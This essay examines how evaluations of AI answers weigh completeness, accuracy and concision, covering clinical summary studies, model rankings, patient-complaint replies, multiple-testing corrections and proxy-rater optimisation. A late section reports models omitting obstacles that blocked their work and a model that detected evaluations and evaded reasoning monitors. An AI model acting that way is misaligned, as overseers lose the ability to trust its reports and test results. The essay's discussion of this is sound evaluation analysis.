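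The 0.0 for concision on radiology reports is an average across five radiologists who disagreed. Their individual averages were 1.2, −0.3, −1.7, 1.2 and −0.6. Each comes from 100 pairs, with standard errors between 0.3 and 0.54, so at least the −1.7 and one of the 1.2s are very unlikely to be chance. The radiologist who gave −1.7 also gave the model 0.8 for completeness and 0.6 for accuracy. Combined, that radiologist's ratings slightly favour the experts if the three criteria have equal weights, and clearly favour them if concision gets half the weight.

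One physician's average scores on patients' questions were exactly 0.0 for both accuracy and concision, with no variation, so that physician must have rated all 100 pairs equal on both. If the headline result pools all the ratings, these 200 make up about a tenth of its ties. They could be correct, since each summary was a single short question, but the physician may not have compared the pairs carefully.

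The completeness result is much safer to apply to other physicians than the concision result, and it holds for every physician in the study on every task. On progress notes, the five physicians' averages for completeness ranged from 2.0 to 3.4, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 3.2 for physicians in general. Their averages for concision ranged from −0.1 to 1.7, and the interval, −0.3 to 1.5, includes zero. The paper reports both results as significant at p < 0.001, but its test pooled 500 ratings, so it did not account for which physicians were chosen.

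The model would still come out ahead of the experts if any invented information disqualified a summary. Hallucinations appeared in 5% of the model's summaries and 12% of the experts', and factual inaccuracies in 2% and 4%. In a separate analysis, physicians looked at 71 pairs that differed in completeness or accuracy and judged what could happen if a clinic used the worse summary. The estimated likelihood of harm was 12% for the model's summaries and 14% for the experts', and the figures for the extent of harm were 16% and 22%. The difference in likelihood is too small to mean much, but asking about harm directly was a good idea, because preference ratings don't show whether an error matters.

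The study has other strengths. The physicians didn't know who had written each summary, the order was random, and the researchers removed formatting differences and corrected for multiple tests. Blinding was especially important because all ten physicians were co-authors. In one case, a physician wrongly assumed that the model, rather than the expert, had invented a urinary tract infection.

So the result holds under most rules for combining the scores, but it covers only short summaries. The summaries averaged between 14 and 47 tokens, and the researchers left out doctor-patient conversations because these were too long for the physicians to read. Two of the three prompts also set a length, partly to match the experts' summaries. Completeness and concision were therefore unlikely to conflict much.

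*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a 2025 review, argues that the design and methods of Van Veen and colleagues' study cast doubt on its claim about outperforming experts. It also stresses that a summary must suit a particular reader and purpose. Van Veen and colleagues concede much of this, noting that a radiologist and an oncologist may want different summaries of the same patient. Still, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical summaries, repeats the 45% and 36% figures without their criteria, as if they described whole summaries, although it later mentions problems with how researchers test summaries.

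### Two later comparisons of summaries

A 2025 study, *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, compared GPT-4o with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical data and reported a separate preference for each criterion.

| Criterion | Medical model preferred | GPT-4o preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 47% | 25% |
| Clinical relevance | 48% | 25% |
| Conciseness | 42% | 25% |

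The medical model leads on all three criteria, so it wins however readers weight them. Its smallest lead, 17 percentage points on conciseness, would be about two standard errors with 100 independent judgments and nearly five with 500. But none of the criteria directly measures completeness. Relevance may cover some of it, since a summary that omits the diagnosis isn't very relevant. If GPT-4o's summaries were longer and fuller, they could lose on conciseness without getting full credit for what they added. Adding completeness as a fourth criterion might therefore change the verdict.

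*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, a study from October 2026, compared summaries of a medical consensus on rehabilitation after meniscus injuries, and the models' summaries generally got high ratings. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two sets of summaries are equivalent. To show that, researchers have to say in advance how large a difference would matter, perhaps half a point out of five, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 would meet this test and one from −0.8 to 0.9 would not, although neither shows a significant difference. High ratings make equivalence harder to judge, because two summaries that both get nearly full marks may differ in ways the scale can't record.

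### Sixteen reviewers and ten questions

In *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models* (2025), by Álvarez-Martínez, Esteban and colleagues, sixteen scientists rated five models' answers to ten questions about extracting useful compounds from agricultural waste. They gave each answer a single mark from 0 to 10, guided by a rubric that defined accuracy, relevance, clarity and depth, which is close to completeness. The rubric set no weights for these criteria, so each reviewer used their own.

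| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.41 | 1.53 |
| Gemini | 7.73 | 1.50 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 7.60 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.36 | 1.51 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.15 | 1.66 |

Claude scored significantly higher than ChatGPT, Llama and Mistral, but not significantly higher than Gemini (p = 0.38). Its lead over Gemini was 0.68, only 0.13 smaller than its significant lead over ChatGPT. The researchers write that Claude and Gemini outperformed the others in "overall accuracy and reliability", but Gemini's score was much closer to ChatGPT's than to Claude's, and the scores covered depth, relevance and clarity as well as accuracy.

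A single question may have put Gemini ahead of ChatGPT for second place. The ninth question asked for a case study, and ChatGPT's mark dropped sharply because it summarised the literature without giving a concrete example. Gemini's average was 0.13 higher, which equals 1.3 points over ten questions. If ChatGPT scored more than 1.3 points below Gemini on the ninth question, it was ahead on the other nine combined, and an evaluator who considered that question unrepresentative would swap the two models. An evaluator who thinks an answer should fail if it doesn't do what was asked would find ChatGPT's current ranking too generous.

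The rubric didn't include concision, and its depth criterion rewards detail, so penalising unnecessary length might also change the models' ranking. Anyone can check this, because the researchers published the questions and all the answers. They also hid the models' identities from the reviewers, who were co-authors.

Each model chose the search terms used to retrieve scientific abstracts for its answers, so its marks reflect its searching as well as its writing. Even if sixteen reviewers are enough to represent scientists in this field, ten questions on agricultural waste can't represent the "scientific questions" in the paper's full title. The models date from August 2024, so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

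### Long replies to patients' complaints

Yong and Chua (2024) had far more raters. They showed 188 people complaints emailed to a hospital, each with the hospital's reply and one by GPT-4. Depending on the complaint, between 87% and 97% of respondents preferred GPT-4's reply. GPT-4's replies had a median score of 8 out of 10 on all four items, while the staff's had a median of 4 on empathy and 5 on the other three. GPT-4's replies averaged 238 words and the staff's 76.

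In a regression, each extra word went with an increase of 0.015 to 0.019 points. Multiplying by the difference of 162 words gives 2.4 to 3.1 points, which is most of the gap. But this overstates the effect of length, because GPT-4 wrote the longer replies and might have scored higher for other reasons. When Yong and Chua analysed the two kinds of reply separately, longer replies scored higher only among those written by staff, while GPT-4's replies scored well whatever their length.

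Perhaps the staff's shortest replies were curt and GPT-4's were all long enough to avoid that, or perhaps GPT-4 was better at apologising. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need 76-word replies from GPT-4 or 238-word replies from staff.

Adding concision to the verdict probably wouldn't reverse it. GPT-4's leads on the four items add up to 13 points, if the medians approximate the averages. With equal weights, the staff would need to lead by more than 13 points on concision, but the largest possible lead on a scale from 1 to 10 is 9.

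A bigger problem is that none of the four items measured accuracy. GPT-4 received only the complaint, so it had no information about what had happened on the ward or what the hospital had done about it. A warm, detailed reply that promises an investigation nobody has started could get top marks from these respondents and make matters worse for the patient. If false statements or promises disqualified a reply, the staff might well beat GPT-4. The second item is also labelled inconsistently, as "completeness" in the abstract's methods and "quality" in its results.

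Yong and Chua conclude that the study supports the effectiveness of language models in resolving complaints. The respondents, 61% of whom worked in health care, judged replies to other people's complaints. The study therefore shows that readers strongly preferred GPT-4's replies, but not that any complaint was resolved.

### Testing several criteria and choosing one to stress

Reporting each criterion separately would have made several of these verdicts clearer, but it increases the risk of a false finding. Suppose two systems are equally good and an evaluator tests them on three independent criteria at the 5% level. The chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With three tasks and three criteria, as in the clinical summaries, the chance across all nine tests is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

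The Bonferroni correction, which Van Veen and colleagues used, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. A result then needs a p-value below 0.017 with three tests and below 0.0056 with nine. This makes real differences harder to detect. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a certain difference in a single test, correcting for three tests lowers that chance to 66%, and correcting for nine lowers it to 51%.

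Holm's method protects against false findings as well as Bonferroni does, but misses fewer real differences. The evaluator sorts the three p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first that fails. With p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, only the smallest passes under Bonferroni, while all three pass under Holm. Ratings on different criteria usually rise and fall together, partly because of the halo effect, so the true risk of a false finding without correction is somewhat below 14% or 37%.

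No correction helps if developers test every criterion and then announce the one their system won. The three invented systems show how easy it is to do this with true claims. Terse's developer can advertise the most accurate and most concise system, Thorough's can advertise one that covers more than twice as much as Terse, and Balanced's can advertise the only one that scores at least 0.65 on every criterion.

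If two systems are equally good on three independent criteria, each has a 7 in 8 chance of scoring higher on at least one, so a system with no real advantage will usually win on something. Choosing between a weighted sum, a floor and an overall preference after seeing the results gives an author even more chances to find a win. The best protection is to choose the criteria and the rule before collecting ratings, and to report every criterion whether or not the system won on it.

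Choosing an automatic measure can also give one criterion more weight than another. In the clinical study, a score called BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference text, tracked the physicians' views on completeness better than their views on concision. Two measures of meaning tracked accuracy best. All the correlations were only about 0.2, so none of these scores would measure its criterion well.

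### An omission that an average could hide

Developers face the same choices when they summarise tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

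An average could easily hide a large drop on a few tests. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on each of 20 tests, and its successor scores 0.60 on two of them. If the other 18 scores stay the same, the average falls only to 0.87. If they each rise by 0.034, the average rises slightly, and the developer could truthfully announce an improvement in the average.

Failing to mention the missing file is a failure of completeness. An accuracy check could miss it, because every sentence in the report may be true. If the file is only one of many relevant points, the omission would barely lower a plain completeness score, and a score that also rewards concision would give the model extra credit for it. This is a good case for a gate, since a report that hides the reason the work failed is worse than useless.

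OpenAI disclosed the result in a separate section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), titled "Blocker Deception", and added in the announcement that instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The wording of the overall verdict still matters, because "similar on most tests" could describe a model with no new problems or one with a serious new problem on a few tests.

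Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that the similar scores are not reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to grow, and concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. It is unclear how much of this applies to any one test. But if a model behaves better because it detects a test, the same score no longer represents the same behaviour, and reweighting the criteria cannot correct for that.

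### Whether raising one rater's scores raises the others'

Developers also use ratings to improve a system, and then claim that the improvement is real. The claim is safer if people whose ratings were not used agree. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, worked out when such people will agree, at least for mild optimisation.

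The researchers take a fixed set of answers and give more weight to those that one rater scored highly. Each answer's weight is proportional to e^(t × r), where r is that rater's score for the answer and a larger t means stronger optimisation. They then check whether the weighted average of the other raters' scores has risen.

Suppose the first rater scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and the other raters' average scores for them are 2, 3 and 3. With t at 0.5, the answers' weights become 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51 instead of a third each. The other raters' overall average rises from 2.667 to 2.814, a gain of 0.147.

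Choi and colleagues show that the gain is approximately

gain = A√d + Bd

d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new weights have moved from equal ones. It is 0 if the weights are still equal and about 0.078 in the example. A is √2 times the correlation between the first rater's scores and the others' average, times the standard deviation of that average. Mild optimisation therefore helps if the correlation is positive and does harm if it is negative. B corrects for what happens at the extremes. B is negative in the example because the other raters see no difference between the first rater's top two answers.

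With A at 0.577 and B at −0.167, the formula predicts a gain of 0.149, close to the true gain of 0.147. Without B, it would predict 0.162.

The researchers tested the formula on ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. The table shows the results at d = 0.10, in each dataset's own units.

| | Summaries | Translations | Stories |
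|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in the other raters' scores | 0.215 | 0.852 | 0.333 |
| Prediction error, using A and B | 0.017 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| Prediction error, using A alone | 0.031 | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| Prediction error, using only the spread of the scores | 0.088 | 0.623 | 0.021 |

The last row is a forecast that would be right if the first rater's errors were unrelated to answer quality. This forecast did much worse on summaries and translations. Consistent ratings are therefore not enough. A rater could consistently reward padding, and optimising for that rater's scores could make the answers worse for everyone else.

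The formula also works for several criteria, because the predicted gain in a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the predicted gains. Suppose a developer optimises for completeness, and A is 0.5 for completeness, 0.1 for accuracy and −0.3 for concision. With equal weights, A for the verdict is 0.1, so the developer can claim an improvement. If concision has half the weight and the other two have a quarter each, A is 0, and any predicted change in the verdict comes from B.

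These results cover only very mild optimisation. Picking the better of two answers usually gives a d of about 0.19, which is already outside the range the researchers checked. When they trained a model, the gain was about half of what reweighting the same answers would have achieved, and the scores came from a second AI model instead of people. Strong optimisation can still go wrong, as it did when researchers trained a model on medical rubrics. A positive A is a reason to start optimising carefully, but the developer should consult the other raters again before optimising much further.

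### What a report has to state

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, which found that only two studies tested their systems on data from other institutions or populations, and only one analysed the risks to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The systems and tasks differed, but the wide range probably also reflects different definitions of hallucination.

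For somebody else to check a verdict on AI answers, the report needs to include:

- the definition of each criterion, in the words the raters saw, and any important quality that nobody rated
- the rule for combining the ratings, including weights, floors and the treatment of ties, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results
- the number of questions, answers and raters, how many people rated each answer, and whether the raters were authors or knew which system they were judging
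- the result on every criterion, with an interval that says whether it covers new questions, new raters or both
- the number of comparisons and any correction for them
- the average length of each system's answers
- the smallest change in the weights or floors that would produce a different winner

If researchers conclude that two systems are equivalent, their report should also give the largest difference they would have considered unimportant. If a developer used any of the ratings to train or select the system, the report should disclose this and give results from raters whose scores the developer did not use.

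Researchers can make most other checks possible by publishing the individual ratings along with the answers. The clinical study's table of averages for each physician was enough to show that the radiologists disagreed about concision. With all 4,500 ratings, a hospital could also count how often GPT-4's summary was worse on accuracy but better on the other two criteria, and decide which summary to prefer in those cases.
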